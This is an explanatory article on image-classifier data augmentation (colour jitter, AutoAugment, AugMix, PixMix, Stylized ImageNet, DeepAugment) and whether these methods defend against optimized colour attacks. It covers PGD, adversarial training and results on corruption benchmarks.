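# Colour jitter, AugMix, PixMix and other data augmentation as defenses against optimized colour attacks

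## Random and worst-case colour changes

Data augmentation trains image classifiers on randomly altered copies of their training images but keeps the labels, so a photograph of a dog is still labelled "dog" after being mirrored, cropped or given a green cast. Random flips and crops are common. Colour jitter randomly shifts the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the whole image. AugMix and PixMix, two later methods, blend an image with altered copies of itself or with patterned pictures from elsewhere. Classifiers trained this way tend to make fewer mistakes on blurred, foggy or faded photographs.

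An optimized colour attack uses the same kinds of alteration to cause errors deliberately. The attacker searches the possible recolourings of one photograph for a version that the classifier gets wrong but a person would still recognise at once. Fog is not chosen to fool the classifier, so a network can do well in fog and badly against the attacker.

### Pixels and colour spaces

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue (RGB), usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten classes such as cats and trucks, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the other relevant collection, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million larger photographs.

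RGB suits screens, but the HSV colour space is closer to how people describe changes of colour. It represents the same information as hue, saturation and value. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, running from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Saturation is the distance from grey, and value is the largest of the three RGB numbers. For example, an orange pixel with red 217, green 118 and blue 33 has a hue of about 28 degrees, and its saturation and value are both about 85%. Turning the hue alone by 120 degrees changes the pixel to 33, 217, 118, a strong green. The same turn applied to every pixel makes an orange cat green without changing its shape.

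The red value in that pixel changed by 184. Much of the research on attacks uses an L-infinity bound, which limits how far any single pixel value may change, usually to 8 out of 255. The green cat far exceeds that limit, though it is still clearly a cat.

Distances in HSV match human vision poorly. For example, pure blue and white share the highest possible value, although blue on a screen has roughly a tenth of white's luminance. CIELUV, a colour space from 1976, was designed to match human vision better. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE, 2020) defines it as "approximately uniform", meaning that equal distances correspond to roughly equal visible differences. For all but the darkest colours, its lightness coordinate is 116 times the cube root of the luminance (as a fraction of white's), minus 16. A surface with 18% of white's luminance thus has a lightness of about 50 on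 a scale of 100. The other two coordinates, u\* and v\*, describe the colour itself.

The choice of colour space affects how noticeable an attack is. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced the ReColorAdv attack, which searches for a harmful recolouring. In the paper's example, the RGB version left bright green blotches on the image, while the CIELUV version looked much more natural.

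### Training on random alterations

A classifier takes an image's pixel values, returns a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, which is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training changes the network's internal weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly.

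Augmentation adds a second average to this procedure. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trace the idea back to 1992 and write it as a nested expectation. With *a* for an alteration, *r* for the distribution that supplies it, θ for the weights and *L* for the loss, training looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim r}\big[L(\theta, a(x), y)\big]\Big]$$

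The goal is to find weights that make the loss small on average over images *x* with labels *y* and over random alterations of each image. Training programs estimate the average over alterations, rather than computing it exactly, by drawing one or two new alterations each time they use an image and accumulating these draws over many passes.

### Two definitions of accuracy

The same nesting gives the first kind of accuracy. Write *f* for the trained classifier, and let the symbol **1** stand for 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. Average-case accuracy is

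$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim r}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(a(x))=y\}\Big]$$

This is the chance that the classifier is right about a random image after a random alteration. For the second kind, let *S* be the perturbation set, all the alterations an attacker may use. Worst-case accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\min_{a\in S}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(a(x))=y\}\Big]$$

Here an image's score is the minimum over all its altered versions, so the image counts as correct only if the classifier gets every version right.

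Suppose the set consists of 100 tints of one photograph, and the classifier labels 95 of them correctly. Its average-case score for that photograph is 95%, but its worst-case score is zero because the attacker will use one of the other five.

Over a whole collection, average-case and worst-case accuracy can be close together or very far apart. For example, two networks might be tested on 100 photographs, each in 100 tints. The first network gets every photograph wrong in exactly five tints. The second gets five photographs wrong in all their tints and makes no other mistakes. Both have an average-case accuracy of 95%, but worst-case accuracy is zero for the first and 95% for the second. Worst-case accuracy can never exceed average-case accuracy over the same set, and the gap between them depends on how the mistakes are spread across the photographs.

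In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) tested random colour changes on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.6% clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. A single random hue shift, applied equally to every pixel in an image, fooled the network on more than 14% of images. When they tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image, stopping at the first that worked, accuracy fell to 5.7%. The two results are not perfectly comparable, because the later tries also changed saturation, by amounts that could grow with each try, so the longer search covered a wider range of colours. Still, the attack only repeated random changes and used no gradients.

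Papers differ on where they put the minimum when defining worst-case robustness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) puts it outside the probability, which taken literally means a single alteration that does the most damage across all images. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) puts it inside, so the attacker chooses a separate alteration for each image. That paper's benchmark, ImageNet-UA, measures accuracy under attacks the defender did not train against. The second definition describes what attackers actually do, and it gives a lower robustness figure.

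Robey and colleagues take a middle position, counting an image as a failure only if the share of alterations that break it exceeds a chosen tolerance. The photograph with five bad tints in 100 passes at a tolerance of 5% and fails at 1%. They argue that strict worst-case training overcompensates for rare events and loses ordinary accuracy. That seems right for colour changes caused by weather and cheap cameras. But the tolerance gives little protection against an attacker who can search for a bad tint, since one is enough.

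### Corruption benchmarks

Most of the evidence for augmentation comes from corruption benchmarks, which are test sets altered by fixed, unoptimized effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the best known, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 effects to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. The effects include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and JPEG compression. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy on degraded images is often 30 to 40% lower than on clean ones.

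The usual score is mean corruption error, or mCE. For each effect *c*, add up the classifier's error rates *E* over the five severities *s*, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an old reference network:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the mean of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps hard effects such as dense fog from outweighing mild ones such as extra brightness. It also makes the mCE a relative measure rather than an error rate. With ordinary training, ResNet-50, a common network, had an mCE of 76.7, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Its error on clean images was 23.9%.

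The benchmark is a limited test of robustness to colour attacks because none of its 15 effects rotates the hue. It also tests every classifier on the same altered images, which were not chosen for that classifier, so mCE is an average-case measure. When Kaufmann and colleagues drew the settings of their attacks at random, the attacks did moderate harm, about as much as common corruptions. Accuracy dropped steeply once they optimized the settings against the classifier.

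### How an attacker searches

The search depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and may only be able to submit images and see the results. A transfer attack is a black-box method in which the attacker alters an image to fool a substitute network and hopes that it also fools the target. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes a colour attack of this kind, which uses a substitute network's gradients to refine the recolouring.

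Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established it in the form that most later work uses. It relies on the same gradient as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels move, in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

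The attack begins at a random point within the permitted distance of the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, then moves each value up or down by a fixed step α, according to the sign of its gradient. The projection, Π in the formula, moves any value beyond the limit back to the limit, and the loop repeats. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a limit of 8 out of 255 and seven steps of size 2. A colour attack can run the same loop on the settings of a recolouring instead of on the pixels.

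PGD can find harmful alterations but cannot prove that none exist. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after an optimized attack, is therefore an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy, and a better search can lower it. One of Mądry and colleagues' hardened networks scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. They found some evidence that the decline levels off. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, though they concede that the search could have missed an isolated worse point.

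The attacker's access to the network also makes a large difference. Direct seven-step attacks reduced that network's accuracy to 50.0%, while the same attacks built on an independently trained copy left it at 64.2%. When the copy was trained only on ordinary images, accuracy stayed at 86.0%. A defence tested only against transferred images can therefore look far stronger than it is.

### Training against the search

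Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, computes the loss on the resulting images and updates the weights to lower it. The next batch faces a new attack on the updated network. As a formula, it is the augmentation objective with the inner average replaced by a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

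Here δ is the change the attacker adds to the pixels. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) says that the method makes training take about ten times as long and substantially reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training in *PRBench*, using pixel noise rather than colour changes. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured each version's accuracy under small uniform random noise and under a 20-step PGD attack.

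| Training | Clean images | Random noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 49.5% |

The noise column covers only images the network classifies correctly when unaltered, so it can exceed clean accuracy. The other two columns cover all test images. Training on random noise removed more than half of the failures under random noise but did almost nothing against the search. Adversarial training helped with both, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by eleven points and made each pass through the training data take ten times as long.

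Colour changes may behave differently from noise. Noise can change each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values independently, whereas a hue shift applied to the whole image is set by a single number. Random draws might cover the range of hue shifts well enough to leave an attacker little to find. More complex recolourings fall between these two cases. Does training on random colours raise worst-case accuracy as well as average accuracy?

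## What each augmentation does to colour and texture

How well an augmentation defends against colour attacks depends partly on the colours and textures it adds to training, which vary greatly between augmentations. Colour jitter can turn an orange cat yellow but leaves the pattern of its fur unchanged. Stylized ImageNet repaints the cat in the style of a random painting. The published version of AugMix has no operation that directly sets hue, saturation or brightness.

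### Colour jitter

Colour jitter adjusts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. *Self-Supervised Learning Through Efference Copies* (2022) gives the arithmetic. The brightness adjustment multiplies every pixel value by a random factor. Contrast adjustment moves each value towards or away from the picture's average grey, while saturation adjustment moves it towards or away from the pixel's own grey. A pixel's grey is about 30% of its red value plus 59% of its green and 11% of its blue. The hue adjustment rotates every pixel's colour by the same random angle on the colour wheel.

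The table shows what each adjustment alone does to the orange pixel from earlier, with values 217, 118 and 33, in a picture whose average grey is 110.

| Adjustment | New value for an old value *x* | Setting | Orange pixel becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | *bx* | *b* = 0.6 | 130, 71, 20 (brown) |
| Contrast | *m* + *a*(*x* − *m*), where *m* is the picture's average grey | *a* = 0.6 | 174, 115, 64 (dull orange) |
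| Saturation | *g* + *s*(*x* − *g*), where *g* is the pixel's own grey, here 138 | *s* = 0.6 | 185, 126, 75 (tan) |
| Hue | Hue angle plus *h* | *h* = 36° | 206, 217, 33 (yellow) |

These settings lie at the edge of the ranges the paper used on CIFAR, where the three factors were drawn uniformly from 0.6 to 1.4 and the hue was rotated by up to 36 degrees either way. Some of its ImageNet experiments doubled these ranges, with factors from 0.2 to 1.8 and rotations of up to 72 degrees. In both cases, about one image in five was left unjittered.

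The wider ranges come from SimCLR, a method that *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced for training networks without labels. The network learns to match two altered crops of the same photograph. These crops usually have similar colours, so without strong jitter the network could match them by colour alone. SimCLR also converts one in five images to greyscale.

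The limit on hue matters most for a defence against recolouring. With a limit of 36 degrees, the orange pixel can range from crimson to yellow, and with a limit of 72 degrees, from magenta to lime green. Neither range includes the 120-degree turn in the earlier example or any shade of blue. The standard implementation, PyTorch's *ColorJitter*, can turn hue by up to 180 degrees either way, which covers the whole colour wheel, but only if whoever trains the network sets the limit that high.

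Papers also differ on the order of the adjustments. PyTorch shuffles them, while *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) always adjusts brightness first, then contrast, saturation and hue. Order matters because programs usually cut off values above 255 after each step. With a brightness factor of 1.4 and a contrast factor of 0.6, brightening first pushes the orange pixel's red value past the limit, giving about 215, 161, 89. Lowering the contrast first avoids the cut-off and gives 244, 161, 89.

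Colour jitter adjusts every pixel in the same way, so four random numbers (for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) and the order of the adjustments determine the result. Pixels that match before the change still match afterwards, and a striped pattern stays striped. Colour jitter can make a texture fainter or stronger but otherwise barely changes it.

*Planckian Jitter* (2022) argues that random changes in hue and saturation do harm where colour defines the class. For example, a network that ignores hue will struggle to tell a lemon from a lime. The paper replaces colour jitter with physically realistic colour changes. These suit a camera moving between daylight and lamplight, but an attacker can also use colour changes that are not physically realistic.

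### AutoAugment and RandAugment

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, left the choice of alterations to a search program. It could pick from 16 operations, most of them from Pillow, a common Python image library. Several of them recur in AugMix and PixMix:

- Posterize keeps only the leading bits of each colour value. With four bits, 256 levels become 16. The orange pixel barely changes, to 208, 112, 32, but smooth shading breaks up into bands.
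- Solarize inverts every value above a threshold. With a threshold of 200, only the red value of the orange pixel changes, from 217 to 38, and the pixel turns dark green.
- Autocontrast stretches the values until the darkest is black and the lightest white, and equalize spreads them evenly over the range. Pillow treats red, green and blue separately here, so both operations can remove a colour cast or create one.
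- Invert produces a photographic negative, in which orange becomes blue.
- Color, despite its name, changes only the saturation. In PyTorch's version it simply calls the saturation function.

A recipe in AutoAugment consists of five pairs of operations, with a probability and a strength for each operation. The search tried about 15,000 recipes per dataset, training a small network with each and favouring those that gave the highest accuracy on held-out images. The final version joins the best five recipes into 25 pairs, and training applies one random pair to each image. One ImageNet pair, for instance, posterizes the image with 40% probability and then rotates it with 60% probability.

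For ImageNet, the search chose mostly operations that change colour or tone. They fill 42 of the 50 slots in the published recipe, and equalize alone fills 17. Invert was one of the most common choices for photographs of house numbers, but the search almost never used it on CIFAR-10. Cubuk and colleagues explain that a digit's colour matters less than how it differs from the background.

None of the 16 operations rotates the hue by an adjustable angle. Invert rotates it by exactly 180 degrees, and solarize changes the hue of some pixels as a side effect. The search also rewarded accuracy on unaltered images, so it did not select for the colours that a network misclassifies most often.

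*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019), from the same group as AutoAugment, replaces the search for a recipe with random selection. It applies *N* operations to each image, all at the same strength *M*, drawn with equal probability from a list of 14 that includes color, contrast, brightness, posterize, solarize and sharpness. With *N* = 2, there are 14 × 14 = 196 possible sequences. Users tune the method by trying a few values of *N* and *M*, whereas AutoAugment had a search space of roughly 10³² recipes.

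Larger networks and larger training sets did best with a higher *M*, so RandAugment can expose two networks to quite different ranges of colour during training.

### AugMix

Applying many operations in a row soon ruins a picture. AugMix gets variety in another way, by running several short chains of operations side by side and averaging the results. Hendrycks and colleagues describe these steps for an image:

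1. Build three chains, each with one to three random operations at random strengths, and run the original image through each.
2. Draw three weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution. At the default setting, every way of dividing the whole into three shares is equally likely.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel with these weights.
4. Draw a number *m* between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, which by default makes all values equally likely. The final image is *m* times the original plus 1 − *m* times the average.

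For example, a photograph might show an orange cat against a pale wall. The first chain posterizes the picture, which changes one of the cat's orange pixels to 208, 112, 32. The second solarizes the original picture, which makes the same pixel dark green at 38, 118, 33. The third rotates the picture and then shifts it sideways, which moves a piece of wall with values 180, 180, 170 to that position. With made-up weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 151, 127, 60. If *m* is 0.4, the final pixel is 178, 124, 49, a slightly duller orange.

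The second chain alone turned the hue by almost 90 degrees, but blending reduced the shift to about 7 degrees. This dilution is meant to keep the picture recognisable. On average, the original supplies half of the final image and each chain a sixth. A single chain supplies more than half in only about one image in six, so strong colour changes seldom reach the final image at full strength.

Texture changes more than colour. The rotated or shifted copies no longer line up with the original, so faint second outlines appear over the cat and the wall. Posterizing also adds bands.

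### The operations AugMix leaves out

AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment but drops contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which covers a square of the image with grey. It also uses no noise or blur. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded these operations because they resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, the benchmark they wanted to test the method on. Training a network on brightness changes, for example, would have given it an unfair advantage on the brightness test.

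This makes the benchmark results more convincing, but it means AugMix treats colour only indirectly. The remaining operations are autocontrast, equalize, posterize and solarize, along with geometric operations such as rotations and shifts. The published method never trains directly on the saturation or hue changes an attacker might make, although solarize and equalize can produce some similar colours.

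Later software lets users choose whether AugMix includes colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness operations. One adaptation of the AugMix code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, leaves them out by default but offers a fuller list that restores them. The training library documented in MosaicML's *composer.algorithms.utils.augmentation primitives* likewise offers a "safe" set, which avoids overlap with ImageNet-C, and an "all" set. The name AugMix alone therefore does not show whether a network was trained with these operations. The fuller set would be the natural choice for a test against colour attacks, where overlap with ImageNet-C is not a concern.

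Apart from benchmark results, colour augmentation also calls for caution because it can change an image's apparent class. Hendrycks and colleagues show this with a bird whose colours are replaced by those of another picture. Training would then attach the old label to what looks like a different species.

### The consistency loss

AugMix makes two altered versions of each image and adds a term to the loss that grows when the network's predictions for the three versions disagree. Write *p*₀ for the predicted probabilities on the original, *p*₁ and *p*₂ for those on the altered versions, and *y* for the correct label. The full loss is

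$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;\,p_1;\,p_2)$$

The first part is the ordinary classification loss, and λ sets the weight of the second. JS stands for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each prediction with the average of all three:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\Big), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{3}(p_0+p_1+p_2)$$

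KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. With *k* running over the classes, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M] = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{M_k}$$

A network that only distinguishes cats from dogs might give the original photograph a 90% probability of being a cat, and the two altered versions 80% and 40%. The average is 70%. The three divergences from it are 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192, and JS is their mean, about 0.11. The classification loss on the original is also about 0.11. If all three predictions were 90%, JS would be zero.

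The formula uses the label only for the original image. For an altered image, it rewards the network only for giving the same prediction as for the other two images, not for predicting "cat". Three identical wrong predictions would also bring JS down to zero, so the classification loss is what pushes the shared prediction towards the right one.

The main limitation for robustness to attacks is that the two altered versions are drawn at random and can miss a rare harmful recolouring. Drawing more versions takes more computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues found only a marginal gain from using three instead of two.

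The term also takes more computation, because the network has to process three versions of every image. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that it needs at least three times the memory per batch. The paper's comparisons train AugMix without the term, so their AugMix figures are for the mixing alone.

### PixMix

PixMix adds material from two outside collections of patterned pictures, whereas the operations so far only rearrange or recolour what is already in the photograph. One collection holds 14,230 fractals, intricate designs that repeat at ever smaller scales, from the art site DeviantArt. The other holds 4,700 feature visualizations, images generated to activate one unit of a neural network as strongly as possible. These come from the early layers of several networks and often look like dense, colourful textures.

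PixMix starts with the photograph and has a 50% chance of applying a standard operation to it, such as rotate, solarize or posterize. It then runs zero to four rounds of mixing, with the number chosen at random. In each round, it blends the current image with either a freshly altered copy of the photograph or a picture from the collections. Under the simplified code in the paper, about 61% of training images contain at least one patterned picture, and 10% are unchanged.

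The blending itself is either additive or multiplicative. For a current value *x* and a value *z* from the other picture, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the two kinds are roughly

$$ax + bz \qquad \text{or} \qquad x^{a} z^{b}$$

The numbers *a* and *b* are random and, unlike AugMix's weights, need not add up to 1. Suppose *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.3, and a violet-blue part of a fractal, with values 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8, falls on the orange pixel. Adding gives a dusty pink with RGB values of about 196, 109 and 88. Multiplying gives a brown of about 156, 85 and 47.

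The next pixel of the cat may fall on a yellow or black part of the same fractal and change in a different direction. The important difference from colour jitter is that two orange pixels that matched before no longer match, so PixMix changes colour locally and adds new texture at the same time. PixMix wasn't designed to imitate attacks, but its changes are closer than a uniform tint to recolourings that vary across the image.

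PixMix keeps the image's original label, since the fractal it mixes in belongs to none of the classes. It uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, without a consistency term. It also needs less computation than AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an average of two operations per image was enough, whereas AugMix uses up to nine.

### Stylized ImageNet

Stylized ImageNet came out of an experiment on whether networks recognise objects by shape or texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

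To change this, the researchers restyled all of ImageNet with 79,434 paintings, using a fast form of style transfer called AdaIN. AdaIN passes a photograph and a painting through a network, shifts and rescales the photograph's internal features until their averages and spreads match the painting's, and turns the result back into an image. The objects mostly keep their outlines, but the image takes on the painting's brushwork and palette.

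Each photograph took its style from only one painting, so training reuses the same repainted copy in every pass through the data. Colour jitter provides more variety because it draws new settings each time. Later versions of style augmentation also draw new styles during training. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024), a study of cameras on spacecraft, samples random style settings and needs no particular painting.

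Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the repainting removed the useful texture by using networks that can only combine evidence from small patches, 9 by 9 pixels in the strictest case. On ordinary ImageNet, such a network's five best guesses included the correct class for 70.0% of images. When it was trained and tested on the stylized version, this fell to 10.0%. A normal ResNet-50 trained and tested on the stylized version scored 79.0%, so the shapes still carried enough information. Training on the stylized images also raised the share of the ResNet-50's decisions that were based on shape from 22% to 81%.

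Colour seems to have mattered much less in these experiments. Networks and people recognised greyscale versions of the test objects just as well as the coloured ones. But the test was easy, because the 160 objects were on white backgrounds and the networks had already classified all of them correctly in colour. The test also removed colour rather than replacing it with the wrong colour, as an attacker would.

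Training can use the stylized images alone or combine them with the originals into one collection twice the size. The researchers also tried a last round of training on ordinary photographs only.

### DeepAugment

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through a damaged neural network. It uses EDSR, a network that sharpens low-resolution pictures, and CAE, one that compresses pictures and restores them. Undamaged, either network returns something close to its input. DeepAugment changes the internal weights, for example by setting some to zero or flipping their signs, and scrambles the signals that pass between layers. The output still shows the original object, but with odd colours, smears and textures.

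In the published outline, the program uses each set of damaged weights for about 20 images on average before replacing it, but changes the interference with the signals for each image. It saves the results, and training then uses the clean dataset together with the EDSR and CAE versions.

Colour jitter has a stated hue range, so it is easy to tell which tints lie outside it. DeepAugment has no such range. Nobody chose the colours it produces, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that they did not select its modifications carefully. Its distortions are varied, but it is hard to predict whether they include anything like a given colour attack.

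A variant called Noise2Net runs the image through a small network with random rather than trained weights and adds the output to the image at a random strength. The weights change with every batch, so it can produce new distortions during training without a stored dataset.

### Later use and comparison

The basic colour adjustments have changed little. A 2025 theoretical paper, *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, still lists brightness, contrast, saturation and hue as the usual parts of random colour distortion. PyTorch's image library still includes AutoAugment's operations, such as posterize, solarize and equalize. Their inclusion is weak evidence of how often people train with them, since software libraries tend to keep old methods. The table shows the methods in their published forms.

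| Method | Colour operations | Texture operations | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | Almost none | Not in ordinary training with labels |
| AutoAugment | Saturation, brightness, contrast, autocontrast, equalize, posterize, solarize, invert | Sharpness, bands from posterize | No |
| RandAugment | Saturation, brightness, contrast, posterize, solarize and others, all at one strength | Sharpness, bands from posterize | No |
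| AugMix | Autocontrast, equalize, posterize, solarize, diluted by blending | Bands, faint second outlines | Yes |
| PixMix | Operations such as posterize and solarize, plus the colours of the patterned pictures | Fractals and feature visualizations | No |
| Stylized ImageNet | Palette of a random painting | Brushwork of the same painting | No |
| DeepAugment | Unplanned changes from damaged networks | Unplanned smears and patterns | No |

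## Gains on corrupted images and costs on clean ones

AugMix and PixMix both made networks much better at recognising corrupted images, and in the original experiments they slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images too. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with AugMix and reduced its mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. Its clean error, the share of unaltered test images it misclassifies, fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues used PixMix to reduce mCE from 78.2 to 65.8 and clean error from 23.9% to 22.6%.

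The two final mCE figures are not directly comparable because the experiments had different baselines and training schedules. The AugMix network was trained on ImageNet from scratch for 180 passes through the data. The PixMix experiments started from a trained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned it for 90 more passes. Relative to their own baselines, AugMix reduced mCE by 15% and PixMix by 16%.

The PixMix experiments also included AugMix, which reached an mCE of 71.0, five points worse than PixMix. This version of AugMix lacked the consistency loss, so the gap probably overstates PixMix's lead over full AugMix. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50, with the average error on ten newer corruptions in the last column.

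| Training | Clean error | mCE | Error on newer corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 78.2 | 61.0% |
| AutoAugment | 22.4% | 73.8 | 58.0% |
| AugMix without consistency loss | 22.8% | 71.0 | 56.5% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 25.4% | 70.9 | 57.6% |
| DeepAugment, EDSR part only | 23.5% | 65.4 | 54.7% |
| PixMix | 22.6% | 65.8 | 44.3% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity bound 8/255 | 45.5% | 92.6 | 68.0% |

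Of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, changes in contrast and brightness are the most similar to a colour attack. AugMix helped most on contrast, where it cut the network's error from 79% to 58% of AlexNet's, and least on brightness, where it cut it from 65% to 58%. AugMix leaves out the contrast operation itself, but autocontrast and equalize exposed the network to some related changes during training. PixMix did about as well on contrast. It helped most with noise and barely at all with blur, whereas AugMix helped with both.

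### Which parts of the methods help

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply the ImageNet-C corruptions to smaller images. The scores are plain average error rates for one network, a Wide ResNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One chain of random operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
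| One chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Several chains mixed, without consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Random operations alone account for almost two thirds of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C. Mixing lowers the error by another 3.9 points, and the consistency loss lowers it by a further 1.9. On CIFAR-100-C, which has ten times as many classes, the consistency loss lowers the error by 3.9 points, about as much as mixing does.

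More mixing can increase error on corrupted images. Combining AugMix with Mixup, which blends two different photographs and their labels, raised the CIFAR-10-C error from 11.2% to 13.3%.

A similar test of PixMix on CIFAR-100-C started from an error of 50.0%. Mixing in only altered copies of the photograph reduced it to 34.1%, mixing in only fractals and feature visualizations reduced it to 31.1%, and using both reduced it to 30.5%. The fractals and feature visualizations help, but most of the gain is possible without them.

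### Corruptions unlike the benchmark

A good ImageNet-C score may partly reflect how closely the training augmentations resemble the test corruptions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) introduced a measure of this resemblance and found that networks did better on corruptions similar to their augmentations. Recent augmentation methods were significantly less robust on corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

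The newer corruptions in the first table come from this work. PixMix has by far the lowest error on them, but its largest gains are on patterns laid over the image. It cut error from 86% to 48% on concentric waves and from 77% to 48% on plasma, a cloudy pattern, but only from 48% to 44% on refraction, which bends the image. The fractals and feature visualizations that PixMix mixes into training images are also overlaid patterns, so their resemblance to the test corruptions may explain much of its lead. The same limit could apply to colour attacks, since an attacker can choose recolourings that look nothing like the training alterations.

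### Costs on ordinary images

Training on Stylized ImageNet improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained on it often matched or surpassed people on distorted images, without having been trained on those distortions. It raised clean error from 23.9% to 27.2% in the AugMix experiments, and to 25.4% in the PixMix experiments.

The AugMix paper again trained a network from scratch on original and restyled images together, while the PixMix paper fine-tuned one that already recognised ordinary photographs. Starting from a trained network probably explains much of the smaller loss of accuracy in the PixMix paper. The AugMix paper also used a gentler restyling, which preserved more of the original content, so restyling strength is unlikely to explain its higher error.

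Adversarial training costs far more. The AugMix paper compares it with augmentation on CIFAR-10, averaging over four kinds of network:

| Training | Clean error | CIFAR-10-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 29.0% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Adversarial | 17.3% | 27.2% |

Adversarial training tripled the error on clean images and barely reduced it on corrupted ones. On ImageNet, it increased the error on both. Augmentation is the better choice when the only concern is corruption such as fog or poor camera quality, since adversarial training is worthwhile only if someone is searching for images that the model misclassifies.

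### When recolouring changes the right answer

The AugMix paper's recoloured bird, which looks like another species, is an example of what the paper calls manifold intrusion. A class's manifold is roughly the set of images that look like real members of the class. Intrusion happens when an altered image falls in another class's manifold but keeps its old label.

The network is then trained on contradictory labels. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of limes, and colour jitter makes 250 photographs of lemons look just like them. If the network cannot tell the two groups apart, cross-entropy is lowest when it gives all these images an 80% probability of "lime" and 20% of "lemon". It still classifies the limes correctly, but with less confidence. With more than 1,000 such lemons, it would classify every lime as a lemon.

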